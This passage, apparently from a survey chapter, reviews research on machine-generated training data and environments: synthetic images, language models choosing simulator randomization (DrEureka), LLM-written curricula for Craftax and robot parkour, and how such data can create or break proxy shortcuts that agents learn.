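Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, so newer generators might have closed the gap. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. For each model, they generated 500 images of each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as a prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on these images alone. The table gives some of the results.

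| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium (2024) | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline wasn't steady, but the newest models were well below the oldest. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer models tended to produce a narrow range of attractive pictures, with a centred object and a plain or blurred background. Detailed captions written from real photographs made the images more varied and more useful, but did little for their fine texture. The test is harsher than most uses of background editing, which keep the real object and add the edited images to the real photographs instead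 of replacing them.

These figures also show how easy it can be to tell generated images from real ones. One simple rule is to call a labelled image synthetic if the classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures gets its class right. This rule would correctly identify 97.9% of the synthetic images and 90.1% of the real ones, or 94% on average. Every network has access to the labels during training, so it could separate the two kinds of image with a rule this simple.

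*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) uses a similar idea. The difference between a classifier's error rates on real and generated images can't exceed the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. For Qwen-Image, the table implies a distance of at least 0.88 out of a possible 1. Kua and Song trained four types of generator on six datasets, without outside data, and added the generated images to the real ones. On five datasets, generators with a larger estimated minimum distance tended to help less. Ordinary augmentation also achieved most of the largest gains.

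Closed commercial generators have had less testing, but one experiment suggests that realistic images can still lack the right variety. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had only 362 images for the task of recognizing injuries in photographs from simulated disasters. They tried several generators, including OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, but none consistently beat AugMix across five tasks. AugMix is a standard method that mixes simple image transformations.

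The researchers wrote 2,000 prompts for gpt-image-1.5 that varied the person's age, gender and background. The resulting pictures were too clean, without the bad lighting, awkward camera angles and dirt over wounds that made the real photographs difficult. The researchers left these factors out of the prompts, and the generator didn't add them on its own.

Other studies have found benefits from generated images. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025), classifiers trained on synthetic images beat classifiers trained on real ones by up to 15% on two test sets of unusual images, one consisting of sketches. In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) improved accuracy by up to 2.8% by generating new versions of only the 30–40% of training images that a network was slow to learn. Generated images can therefore be useful on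 average even if they carry a trace of the generator, though neither of these figures is a worst-group accuracy.

It is harder to tell whether the latest generators leave weaker traces. *GenSyn10* (2026) notes that existing synthetic-image benchmarks omit recent open models such as FLUX.2. In Kuturin and colleagues' tests, detectors still scored between 0.919 and 0.979 on generator families they had not trained on, so different generators seem to share some traces. But the score for one individual generator was only 0.366.

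### Text and environments written by models

The arithmetic of the bird example also applies to text. Suppose that most comments mentioning a religion in a dataset are toxic, and a language model writes harmless ones to restore the balance. If the model's comments are more polite or better punctuated than the human ones, a classifier could learn that a mention of religion is harmless in tidy prose and toxic otherwise. It would then still misjudge ordinary people's comments. The equivalent of Hirota and colleagues' remedy would be to have the model rewrite both toxic and harmless comments, and to drop the originals.

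In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), small language models gained 2.0 to 2.8 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after training on synthetic text without any additional real text. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence, and a higher average score doesn't show whether the models picked up regularities in the generated text.

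Traces of the generator could also affect tests for shortcuts. If a language model rewrites a sentence to remove a suspected pattern and a classifier changes its answer, the cause could be the missing pattern or the new style. A second rewrite that keeps the pattern would help to show which.

In simulated environments, the artifact could be a pattern in how a model lays out levels. Suppose designers keep their old CoinRun levels, which have the coin at the far right, and add levels written by a language model, which have it elsewhere. If the new levels have wider platforms or fewer monsters, an agent could learn to look for the coin in those levels and run to the right in the rest. This could happen even if the reward code were correct. Generating all the levels with one program that draws the coin's position independently of everything else would remove the clue.

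## Language models choosing what a simulator randomizes

Robot simulators can already randomize their physical settings, so a language model can help just by choosing which settings to vary and how widely, without writing any levels or scenes.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of whether a language model could choose what a simulator randomizes. It used GPT-4 and a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, which had to run forward at 2 metres per second.

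### The three steps of DrEureka

GPT-4 first writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy with each one and returns the scores to GPT-4, which revises its code. The prompt also includes a request for safe behaviour, such as smooth leg movements. Without that request, the robot learned to drag its hip along the ground in simulation and fell on its face at the starting line in the real world.

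The second step tests the best policy in simulations that change one physics parameter at a time and leave the others at their defaults. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become that parameter's tested range. For joint friction, the search went as high as 10, but the policy succeeded only at values up to 0.01.

Ma and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a list of 13 parameters with their tested ranges. They asked which parameters were worth randomizing and how widely, and warned that more randomization makes the task harder to learn. They collected 16 separate answers, trained a policy on each, and ran the policies on a real five-metre track. For comparison, they kept GPT-4's reward and changed only the randomization.

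| Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's choices, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| Full tested ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 ± 0.58 |
| Human-designed | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| Random choices within the tested ranges | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 ± 1.80 |
| GPT-4's choices without the tested ranges | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 ± 1.25 |

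GPT-4's choices gave the fastest robots on average, but the comparisons rest on few runs. Ma and colleagues trained each configuration with three random seeds, and the fixed settings seem to have had about three runs each, since runs of 5, 5 and 4.5 metres would give exactly the distance and spread reported for the human-designed settings. With three runs, the standard error of the average speed for the full tested ranges is about 0.26 m/s, more than the 0.23 m/s gap between that average and GPT-4's. GPT-4's speed advantage over human-designed randomization is clearer, but robots trained with the human-designed settings went slightly further.

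The human settings were also at a disadvantage because their designers had chosen them for a different reward, whereas the tested ranges came from a policy trained on GPT-4's reward.

Ma and colleagues also tried two search methods that adjust the ranges after trials on the real robot. Starting from the tested ranges, the better method reached 1.46 m/s. Each method could train only 16 policies, which is very few for tuning both ends of 13 ranges.

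On a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube. With GPT-4's configurations, the hand averaged 4.67 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human design, but dropped the cube sooner on average. Both the reward and the randomization differed between the two, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

### How much physical common sense the choices needed

The explanations GPT-4 generated for its choices are sensible. It kept the robot's bounciness low because the task was running, and varied gravity slightly to imitate gentle slopes. A sideways pull of 0.2 against the normal 9.8 is equivalent to a slope of just over one degree. The table shows six of the 13 ranges in Ma and colleagues' published example.

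| Parameter | Tested range | GPT-4's range | Share of width kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 | 45% |
| Bounciness | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% |
| Added mass | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 | 40% |
| Motor strength | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 | 67% |
| Joint friction | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 | 50% |
| Change in gravity | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 20% |

Seven of the 13 ranges are exactly half as wide as the tested range, and all except gravity's are 40% to 67% as wide. A rule that halved each tested range around the simulator's default value might have done nearly as well, but Ma and colleagues didn't try one.

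Random choice is a weaker baseline than such a rule, and beating it doesn't require much knowledge of physics. If both ends of a range are drawn uniformly at random, the range contains any given value at most half the time, so the chance that 13 such ranges all contain the real robot's values is at most 1 in 8,192.

GPT-4 did badly when it had to supply the scale of each parameter itself. Without the tested ranges in the prompt, 15 of the 16 policies were so jerky and dangerous that the researchers scored them as zero. Many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. The result was the same when the prompt gave the wide ranges from the start of the search, which let the robot's centre of mass shift by up to 10 units, presumably metres. Common sense about a small robot should have ruled out most of that range. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might do better unaided.

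### A list written by people

DrEureka mostly tests how well GPT-4 sets ranges, one of the three tasks of proposing distinguished earlier. The prompt allows GPT-4 to leave parameters out, but in the published examples for all three of the study's tasks it randomized every listed parameter, so these examples provide no evidence that it can tell important factors from unimportant ones.

Ma and colleagues drew up the list of properties themselves from the documentation of the simulator, Isaac Gym, and discarded those that had no effect. They also added four joint parameters that the human-designed setup did not randomize: stiffness, damping, friction and inertia. Some of GPT-4's advantage over the human-designed setup could therefore come from the researchers' longer list.

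In the study's third task, the simulator left out an important factor. The robot had to balance on a soft, hollow yoga ball, but the simulator could only model a rigid one. The researchers told GPT-4 about this limitation in the prompt. GPT-4 responded with wide ranges for the ball's friction and bounciness, but it had no parameter for softness.

The robot still stayed on the real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, where it was loosely tethered to a person, and for over four minutes outdoors. Varying related properties may have partly made up for the missing one. No human-designed configuration was available for comparison.

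### Whether GPT-4 remembered the human settings

The human-chosen settings for the walking robot were public, so GPT-4 could have seen them in training. Ma and colleagues argue that it did not rely on them, because a model that had memorized the settings should have produced workable ranges even without being given the tested ones, and GPT-4 did not.

The failure is good evidence that GPT-4 could not reliably recall a complete working configuration, but it doesn't rule out partial memory. Four of the 13 parameters were absent from the human setup, so GPT-4 could not have recalled values for them from it, and one bad range can ruin a policy. Even a modest-looking guess of 0 to 0.1 for joint friction reaches ten times the highest value that the first policy could handle.

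The one policy that worked also complicates the argument. The 16 policies averaged 0.09 m/s and 15 of them scored zero, so the other must have run at about 1.4 m/s, roughly as fast as robots trained with the human settings. A more direct test would compare the numbers GPT-4 wrote without help to the published human ones.

The argument also applies only to the ranges. GPT-4 may well have learned in training which factors robotics researchers usually randomize, but the experiment couldn't show this because the prompt supplied the factors.

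### Agents that run more of the process

Later systems automate more of the work around these choices. *AURA* (Zhu, Tanaka and Hong, 2025) used GPT-4.1 agents, which could consult a database of earlier attempts, to write the rewards and randomization for several stages of training a small humanoid robot. In the first of five rounds, the version without human rewards did worse than a human-designed baseline. By the last round, it scored about four times the baseline in simulation for staying upright and three times for following a commanded speed.

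A version that started from human-designed rewards ended up performing worse than the one that didn't. Zhu and colleagues suggest that expert examples may have biased the model towards similar solutions. If the same applies to lists of factors, showing a model the designer's list could make it less likely to propose factors the designer left out. But the experiment compared whole training plans and did not isolate the choice of factors. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the database can bias later proposals if it lacks variety.

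*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids choosing what to randomize by having one of its agents search the simulator's code for every available randomization term and connect them all. The system then uses human feedback to adjust some ranges, such as those for object mass and starting position. It also fits the simulator's physics to recorded movements of the real robot.

An exhaustive search of this kind can catch a parameter that an engineer forgot to switch on, but not one that the simulator lacks. Li and colleagues did not test the randomization step separately, so its contribution is unknown. Their results show that a policy's success in simulation can be a poor guide to transfer. In three of the four simulators, policies for lifting a box succeeded every time, but on real robots they succeeded in eight, eight and two of ten trials.

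Current simulators let users randomize many parameters. *Isaac Lab* (2025) lists friction, mass, gravity and joint inertia among the physical ones, and materials, lighting and background textures among the visual ones. The simulator also supports automatic domain randomization, which adjusts ranges according to how well the policy is doing. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this method is still limited to the parameters that somebody selected.

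### Scoring simulated scenes for realism

GPT-4 set DrEureka's ranges without images of either the simulated scene or the real one. *DexSim2Real* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead gave simulated images and real reference photographs to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V rated the realism of each simulated image from 1 to 10, based on lighting, texture, geometry and physical plausibility. A search algorithm then adjusted the distribution of the simulator's settings to raise the score. The list of settings was again fixed: friction, mass, three lighting parameters, texture noise and camera position.

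Maximizing realism alone could shrink the distribution to a single convincing scene. To prevent this, the search maximizes

E[*s*(ξ)] + λ*H*(*p*),

where *s*(ξ) is the realism score for settings ξ, *p* is the distribution from which the settings are drawn, and *H*(*p*) is its entropy, which is higher when the settings are more spread out. The weight λ controls how much variety counts relative to realism. The table gives average success rates over six tasks with a real robot hand.

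| Weight on variety (λ) | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6% |
| 0.1 | 74.1% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.8% |
| 0.7 | 72.3% |

Rewarding realism alone gave a success rate 6.6 points lower than the best balance of realism and variety, and putting too much weight on variety reduced it by nearly as much. The best success rate is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose λ by comparing these same rates.

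The scores contained useful information, since replacing them with random numbers lowered success to 67.1%, close to the 65.8% from ordinary randomization with hand-tuned ranges. Zeng and colleagues also report that the search brought friction closer to its measured value, although it isn't clear how a still image would reveal friction.

DrEureka scored 65.1% on the same tasks, but this does not fairly compare realism scores with ranges chosen by a language model, because Zeng and colleagues' full system also has touch sensors and a staged curriculum. With hand-tuned ranges, that system scored 20.6 points higher than the plain baseline, which also used hand-tuned ranges. Zeng and colleagues did not try DrEureka's ranges in their system.

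Even with the best λ, the search narrowed the variation, reducing entropy by 18% compared with a uniform distribution. Zeng and colleagues consider this reduction small. If each of the seven settings had ten possible values, there would be 10 million combinations, and an 18% reduction would be equivalent to keeping about 6.6 values of each setting, or only 5.5% of the combinations.

Which combinations the search excludes matters more than how many. It avoided extreme darkness and overexposure because they look unlike the reference photographs, so a robot trained this way may be unprepared for a power cut. If every reference photograph shows the same blue table, scenes with blue tables will also get higher realism scores, and the robot could still rely on table colour as a proxy.

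### Which factors help on real robots

A simulator can draw unusual scenes with accurate light and shadow, so more realistic rendering doesn't have to reduce variety. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied realism and variation separately in more than 10,000 real-world trials. They used only simulated demonstrations to train a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Better rendering improved the model's success on the real robot, but raising the quality beyond a medium level added little.

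They also randomized five factors one at a time. These are the average success rates over five tasks:

| Factor randomized in training | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Distracting objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Randomizing table height helped most, even though the real-world tests deliberately varied the background, lighting, objects and their positions. Tobin and colleagues had kept table height fixed, which may have been right for a network that only had to locate objects. Still, their choice shows how easily an expert's list can omit a factor that later proves important.

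Unrealistic variation sometimes helped too. When Jin and colleagues changed the background in every frame instead of once per attempt, the average success rate rose from 15.4% to 21.0%. Real wall textures don't change between frames, so a model that scored whole videos for realism would probably have rejected these videos.

None of these researchers directly compared a language model's choice of factors with an expert's. DrEureka comes closest, but both its lists of factors and its ranges differed from the human ones. A cleaner test would keep the simulator, reward and method of setting ranges the same, and vary only whether an expert or a model chose the factors. Experts and models could also rank the factors in the five-factor study without seeing its results, and their rankings could then be checked against those results.

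Some recent agents can change the simulator itself, so they aren't limited to a fixed list. In *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent corrects its simulator after each of a few trials on a physical robot, using about ten minutes of robot time in total. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), agents running on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra propose changes to the simulator, which take effect only after an automatic check. Such an agent might have been able to make the simulated yoga ball soft, but only if it had first recognized that softness was missing.

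## Language models writing training environments as code

A language model that writes an environment as a program can vary more than one that only sets the ranges of a simulator's parameters. It can arrange objects in new ways, change what the learner starts with, alter some of the rules and define what counts as success.

### What code can change

If engineers describe an obstacle course with only two numbers, the width of its gaps and the height of its steps, they can vary those sizes but can't add a ramp that ends in a narrow beam. A program can build the ramp and the beam, repeat them in a loop, and sample new sizes each time it runs, so one program can produce any number of courses.

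The software that runs the model's code still limits what that code can change. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write levels for Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and descends through nine floors. The model's code can place blocks, creatures and supplies freely and choose the player's starting equipment. Its goals can only combine achievements that the game already has, such as collecting coal or defeating a zombie. It can change only 12 numbers in the game's rules, including how much damage monsters do and how quickly the player gets hungry, so it can't add new behavior such as zombies that fly.

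In some systems, a language model writes the whole game. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write games in JavaScript, including their rules and artwork, though only small two-dimensional games are practical so far. *OCTAX* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2025) runs games on an emulator of CHIP-8, a simple computing platform from the 1970s, and language models can write new games for it. The CHIP-8 display has only 64 by 32 pixels, each either on or off, so its games cannot vary an object's colour.

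### Picking levels to suit a learner

Most systems that write environments also choose which ones the learner trains on next. In *unsupervised environment design*, a process called the teacher picks environments to suit a learner called the student. The student is trained to maximize its reward, while the teacher looks for environments that score well on some measure of usefulness. Domain randomization is the special case in which the teacher rates every environment equally and so picks at random.

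One common measure is *regret*, the difference between the best achievable score on a level and the student's score. Another is *learnability*, defined as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the student's success rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when the student succeeds half the time. The table compares the two measures when success scores 1 and failure scores 0.

| Level | Success rate | Learnability | Regret |
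|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but the student always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Possible, and the student succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row matters for proxies. The standard agent in the CoinRun replication got a moved coin about 59% of the time. A program that placed coins at random would have a learnability of 0.24 for this agent, so a teacher would readily use it. But if the program always put the coin where an agent running right would miss it, learnability would be zero. The teacher would treat the level as too hard, although it separates the coin from the end of the level better than any other. Regret would be at its maximum, but calculating it requires the best achievable score, which designers of complex environments usually have to estimate.

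Learnability can also be high for a useless level. If success depends on a coin toss, the student will keep succeeding half the time without learning anything. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest also measuring whether the success rate is changing.

### Eurekaverse and the robot dog

*Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Eurekaverse, an early system that combined generated code with feedback from the learner. It was used to teach parkour to a Unitree Go1, the four-legged robot from the DrEureka study. GPT-4o started from a description of the task and one example program, and wrote programs that each returned a grid of ground heights and eight points for the robot to reach. An automatic check rejected terrain that was too high or changed height too sharply.

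The system trained eight policies at once, each on its own set of courses, then tested every policy on all the courses generated so far. It usually continued from the best policy. GPT-4o rewrote the courses that had trained this policy, using information such as the policy's success rate and the height of the terrain. Five rounds took about 24 hours on eight GPUs and cost around $15 in OpenAI fees.

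Liang and colleagues tested the final policy on 20 simulated courses that GPT-4o had not received, each at ten levels of difficulty. The policy reached nearly two more goals on average than one trained on courses designed by people, and did almost as well as one trained directly on the test courses. Training on randomly placed ramps and boxes produced no improvement.

The policy also worked on the real robot, where it jumped gaps of up to 75 cm, longer than the robot's body, and climbed boxes over 50 cm high. On a ramp, the policy trained on human-designed courses damaged the robot, so the researchers cut its trials short. Those courses came from an earlier project whose robot had motors about 40% stronger, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

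Feedback from the learner was important. When GPT-4o made the courses harder every round without information about the policy, early progress was similar to the full system's, but performance later fell as the courses stopped matching the robot's abilities. A fixed set of courses generated for maximum diversity also did worse than the full system.

These results don't show that GPT-4o found factors that people missed. The test courses used boxes, ramps, stairs, balance beams and other obstacles from earlier research on robot parkour, much of which GPT-4o could have read about. The robot also coped with chairs and railings beside a real staircase, although the simulation included nothing like them. Liang and colleagues think this was partly because they added random noise and blackouts to the robot's simulated depth images. People chose that variation, and the terrain programs couldn't have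 produced it.

### How Dreaming in Code builds a curriculum

DiCode, a system built by Mitsides and colleagues, aims to prepare an agent for one difficult game, Craftax, by generating easier versions of it. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, writes these levels as code. An earlier system, OMNI-EPIC, also wrote environments as code but treated each as a separate challenge.

DiCode keeps an archive of levels, starting with four that the researchers wrote by hand. Their tasks are to collect coal, to defeat a zombie, to make a wooden pickaxe, and to eat, drink and sleep. The archive stores each level's code, its description, the agent's recent success rate, and which earlier level it came from.

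To make a new level, DiCode first picks a parent from the archive. A level is eligible if the agent succeeds on it at least half the time, and on any existing offspring less than a quarter of the time each, so DiCode can reuse a parent whose earlier offspring are still too hard. It picks among the eligible levels in proportion to their learnability, so a level with a 50% success rate is about five times as likely to become a parent as one with a 95% success rate.

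The language model then receives the parent's description, the agent's results on it, and the agent's success rate for each achievement in the ordinary game. The researchers instruct the model to make one main change at a time. For example, level 112 provided workstations and extra supplies so that the agent could practise making iron armour. Once the agent was good at this, the model wrote level 143, which removed both, so the agent had to do more itself.

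In a second request, the model turns the English description of the new level into Python code, with programs for similar levels as examples. The agent then plays the level briefly, and DiCode discards any code that crashes or doesn't compile. About 60% of the programs pass. DiCode requests 12 at a time to fill ten places, and uses archived levels for any places left over.

The agent always gets 20% of its experience from the ordinary game. In every second round of training, new levels supply 53% and archived levels supply 27%. In the other rounds, archived levels supply the remaining 80%.

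### Results in Craftax

Mitsides and colleagues trained each agent for two billion steps and tested it on 1,024 new worlds from the ordinary game. The table shows the mean return, where return is the total reward an agent earns in an episode.

| Training | Mean return |
|---|---|
| DiCode with Qwen3-235B | 48.55 |
| DiCode with parents picked at random | 46.44 |
| DiCode with an 80-billion-parameter model | 45.88 |
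| DiCode with a 30-billion-parameter model | 44.38 |
| DiCode setting only the goals | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training, the best baseline | 41.59 |
| DiCode without the parent level or the agent's results | 41.12 |

DiCode improved on the best baseline by 17%. The biggest differences were in skills that need a lot of preparation. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline, and reached the Gnomish Mines, two floors down, in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, which the baseline agents never did.

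Most of DiCode's advantage over ordinary training came from letting the model change the levels' starting conditions and rules. When the model could only choose goals from a list, DiCode kept about 18% of that advantage.

The larger models also did better, and the smallest kept only 40% of the advantage. All three belong to the same family and used the same prompts, so model size is the likely reason. The best current models are well ahead of these and might write even better levels.

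Choosing parents at random lowered the mean return only slightly, but the success rate against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%. Which level the model builds on seems to matter much more later in the game.

The last row suggests that the language model's general knowledge of the game wasn't enough. The model had the full rules of Craftax but no information about how the agent was doing, and training on its levels worked no better than ordinary training. However, this version also lacked the description of a parent level, so it had no existing level to improve. A version that received the parent but not the agent's results would show how much the feedback contributed.

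### Competence in the ordinary game

The baselines had fewer ways to help the agent. Three of them were existing methods that choose among random seeds, the numbers that determine the layout of the terrain. They couldn't start the agent with a pickaxe or weaken a monster. None of the three beat ordinary training, so choosing layouts seems to be of little use in Craftax. A fairer baseline would be a simple program that chose starting equipment, creatures and rule settings at random through the same interface. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the gain required a language model.

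DiCode also took about 32 hours per run, compared with about nine for ordinary training, although every agent trained for the same number of steps. DiCode spent nearly half of that time recompiling the training program each time the levels changed. In 32 hours, ordinary training could have covered around seven billion steps instead of two billion, which might have closed some of the performance gap.

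The gain shows that the agents became more competent, but not that they relied less on proxies. The tests used the ordinary game, where any proxy that worked in ordinary training would still work. For example, the Gnomish Mines are always dark, so an agent that recognized gnomes partly by the darkness around them would not lose points. The interface would apparently let the language model put gnomes on the sunlit surface, which would separate gnomes from darkness, but an agent trained this way would score no higher for it in these tests.

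The researchers' instructions also steered the model away from such levels by telling it to avoid "sideways" robustness unless that clearly helped the agent progress in the ordinary game. The model could vary a level's layout if the agent did well on the level but poorly in the ordinary game. Varying the layout guards against proxies that exist only in the generated levels, but not against those that also hold in Craftax itself. DiCode's results are therefore only weak evidence about whether the model could have found such proxies if asked.

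Generated levels can introduce new proxies. Each of the four handwritten levels has three cows four to eight tiles from the agent, so an agent trained only on levels like these could learn that food is always close by. Ordinary Craftax doesn't guarantee nearby food, so the 20% of training that uses it should weaken this expectation.

### When the goal or reward is wrong

A program that runs without errors can still teach the wrong thing. DiCode's agents tended to ignore a level's goal because Craftax also gives rewards for easy achievements, such as eating and collecting common materials. An agent in a level about fighting gnomes could get more reward by gathering wood. This also gave the language model misleading feedback, because an agent's failure to defeat the gnomes could mean either that they were too strong or that the agent hadn't tried.

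Mitsides and colleagues responded by giving the agent a bonus for completing the goal. Its size in training cycle *t* is

*B*<sub>t</sub> = max(*d*, 2*R*<sub>t−1</sub>),

where *R*<sub>t−1</sub> is the agent's average return in the ordinary game during the previous cycle and *d* is a minimum. An agent that averages 20 points would therefore get at least 40 for completing the goal, and the bonus grows as the agent improves. The system also withholds rewards for anything that the starting conditions have already provided. An agent that begins with a wooden pickaxe, for instance, gets nothing for making one. The researchers didn't test DiCode without the bonus, so its effect on the final score is unknown.

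DiCode does not directly check that a level's code matches its description. Learnability catches some mistakes, since it is zero for goals the agent can never reach or always reaches. But the code for a level meant to teach the agent to make iron armour might mistakenly set collecting iron as the goal. If the agent collects iron half the time, the level will look ideal, and DiCode may use it as a parent for more levels.

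PlayTrain's automatic check has a similar gap. It confirms that a game works with standard training software, then plays the same random moves in two copies of the game and checks that the images match. Every game in the study passed on the first attempt, which shows that the games were reproducible. But a game that rewarded the player for falling into a pit could also pass. Truong and colleagues rely on people to notice such errors by playing the game in a web browser, and then ask the language model to correct them.

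Faults like these are especially harmful when someone is trying to break the link between a proxy and a goal. If a language model moves the coin in CoinRun but its code still gives the reward at the end of the level, the new levels will strengthen the agent's habit of going to the end, which they were meant to remove.

### Environments for language-model agents

Language models also need environments when they are the learners. An agent that fixes software or books flights can practise in a copy of the software or website, where its mistakes do no harm. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers generate such environments.

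Many systems convert existing data into interactive tasks. SWE-Gym, for example, packages software problems and their fixes from 11 Python projects so that an agent can write and test its own fixes. Others imitate real systems. VeriEnv, for instance, uses a language model to clone websites. A few start from almost nothing, such as gg-bench, which has a language model invent new two-player games.

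Li and colleagues find that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly but have done much less to measure its diversity, complexity or realism. Their table of representative systems includes 14 that imitate real-world software and games, and it doesn't list diversity as an evaluated property for any of them. Correctness alone does little to stop an agent from learning proxies. For example, if a thousand working copies of shopping sites all had the checkout button in the same corner, an agent could learn to click that corner without reading the button.

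Language-model agents do learn shortcuts of this general kind. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to use tools such as web search and code execution. When a cue in the training tasks was correlated with a tool, agents could learn to use that tool whenever the cue appeared. This increased tool calls by up to 39% in tests where the cue was present but the tool was unnecessary.

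The shortcut appeared only in agents that had already learned to use the tool reliably. Better training environments could therefore make agents more prone to such shortcuts by making them more competent, unless the environments also vary the cue. Yang and colleagues instead used a reward that takes into account whether the tool was necessary, which greatly reduced unneeded calls without harming task performance.

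*SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent to build three-dimensional worlds in which language-model agents learn to navigate. The coding agent writes code for streets, buildings and obstacles in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. Software then checks for problems such as overlapping objects, and a model that can interpret images compares screenshots with the original request. In one case, these checks found that a maze had five collisions and no clear path. The coding agent removed the surplus obstacles and saved the procedure for later use.

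On a scale from 0 to 1 for the quality of the worlds, a coding agent working alone scored 0.16. Purpose-built tools raised this to 0.45, these checks added 0.10, and letting the agent save new tools and procedures added another 0.21. The platform also confirms that a walkable route connects the start to the goal, which prevents one common kind of impossible task.

In the main learning experiment, an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B attempted batches of routes and wrote rules for itself after each failure, such as turning around first if the goal is behind it. The researchers left the model's weights unchanged. The coding agent made the routes harder whenever the success rate passed a threshold. These are the success rates on a separate navigation benchmark:

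| Training environments | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Difficulty adjusted to the agent | 90% |
| Fixed difficulty | 72% |
| No training | 50% |

The adjustment involved only two factors, path length and obstacle density, which the researchers had chosen and divided into eight levels. The experiment therefore supports adjusting known factors to suit the learner, but it doesn't test whether the coding agent can name new ones.

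Another experiment in the study is more relevant to proxies. The researchers kept training at 200 attempts and spread them over between one and 30 generated worlds. With more worlds, the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B rose by 5.5 percentage points. The extra variety must have helped, because the amount of practice was the same. *SimWorld Studio* also reports gains on the separate benchmark, SimWorld-MMNav, and presents them as evidence that agents had not learned shortcuts specific to the generated worlds. But the benchmark seems to come from the same family of simulators. If its streets and buildings resemble those in training, a shortcut could work in both.

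### Testing a suspected proxy with generated code

PlayTrain could make it much easier to test for proxies in games. Truong and colleagues used it to make simplified copies of 24 existing games, including CoinRun, and to create variants from short written requests. Some variants change numbers, such as the number of balls in the brick-breaking game Breakout. Others change the structure of the game world or only its appearance. For example, one variant moves Frostbite, an Arctic survival game, to a jungle without changing the rules.

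Moving the coin in CoinRun should take a single request of this kind. One standard algorithm needed 81 million training steps to match the average human score on PlayTrain's version of the game. At the average speed reported for that setup, this would take about four minutes on a machine with four graphics processors.

However, Truong and colleagues report results for agents trained separately on the original games and the variants. Training an agent on Arctic Frostbite and testing it on the jungle version would show whether it depended on the scenery. Training on both versions and testing on a third, such as a desert, would show whether the generated variation had reduced that dependence.

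A low score in the new version could also mean that the agent was confused. To check for this in their maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the agent's score on levels where the proxy and the true goal agree, its score on levels where they differ, and how well it achieved the *proxy* goal on those differing levels. Agents that did badly on the true goal tended to do well on the proxy, which points to goal misgeneralization. The researchers already knew the proxy in each game, but the same measurements would work with levels written by a language model, provided someone had checked the reward code.

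## Models of human interestingness for choosing tasks

A language model can write far more environments than an agent has time to train on, so the system needs a way to choose among them. Measures such as learnability exclude environments that are too easy or too hard, but leave many pointless ones. For example, an agent that has learned to lay a table could keep learning to arrange the silverware in slightly different ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to filter out such tasks.

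Earlier researchers tried to define interestingness with formulas, and agents exploited them. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only superficially. An agent rewarded for seeking what it can't predict may get stuck watching television static, which is always unpredictable but contains nothing to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call this the "Noisy TV" problem in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*.

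Zhang and colleagues reasoned that people often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a language model trained on their writing may have learned their standards. A *model of interestingness* is a language model prompted to judge which tasks people would find new and worth learning.

### How OMNI picks tasks

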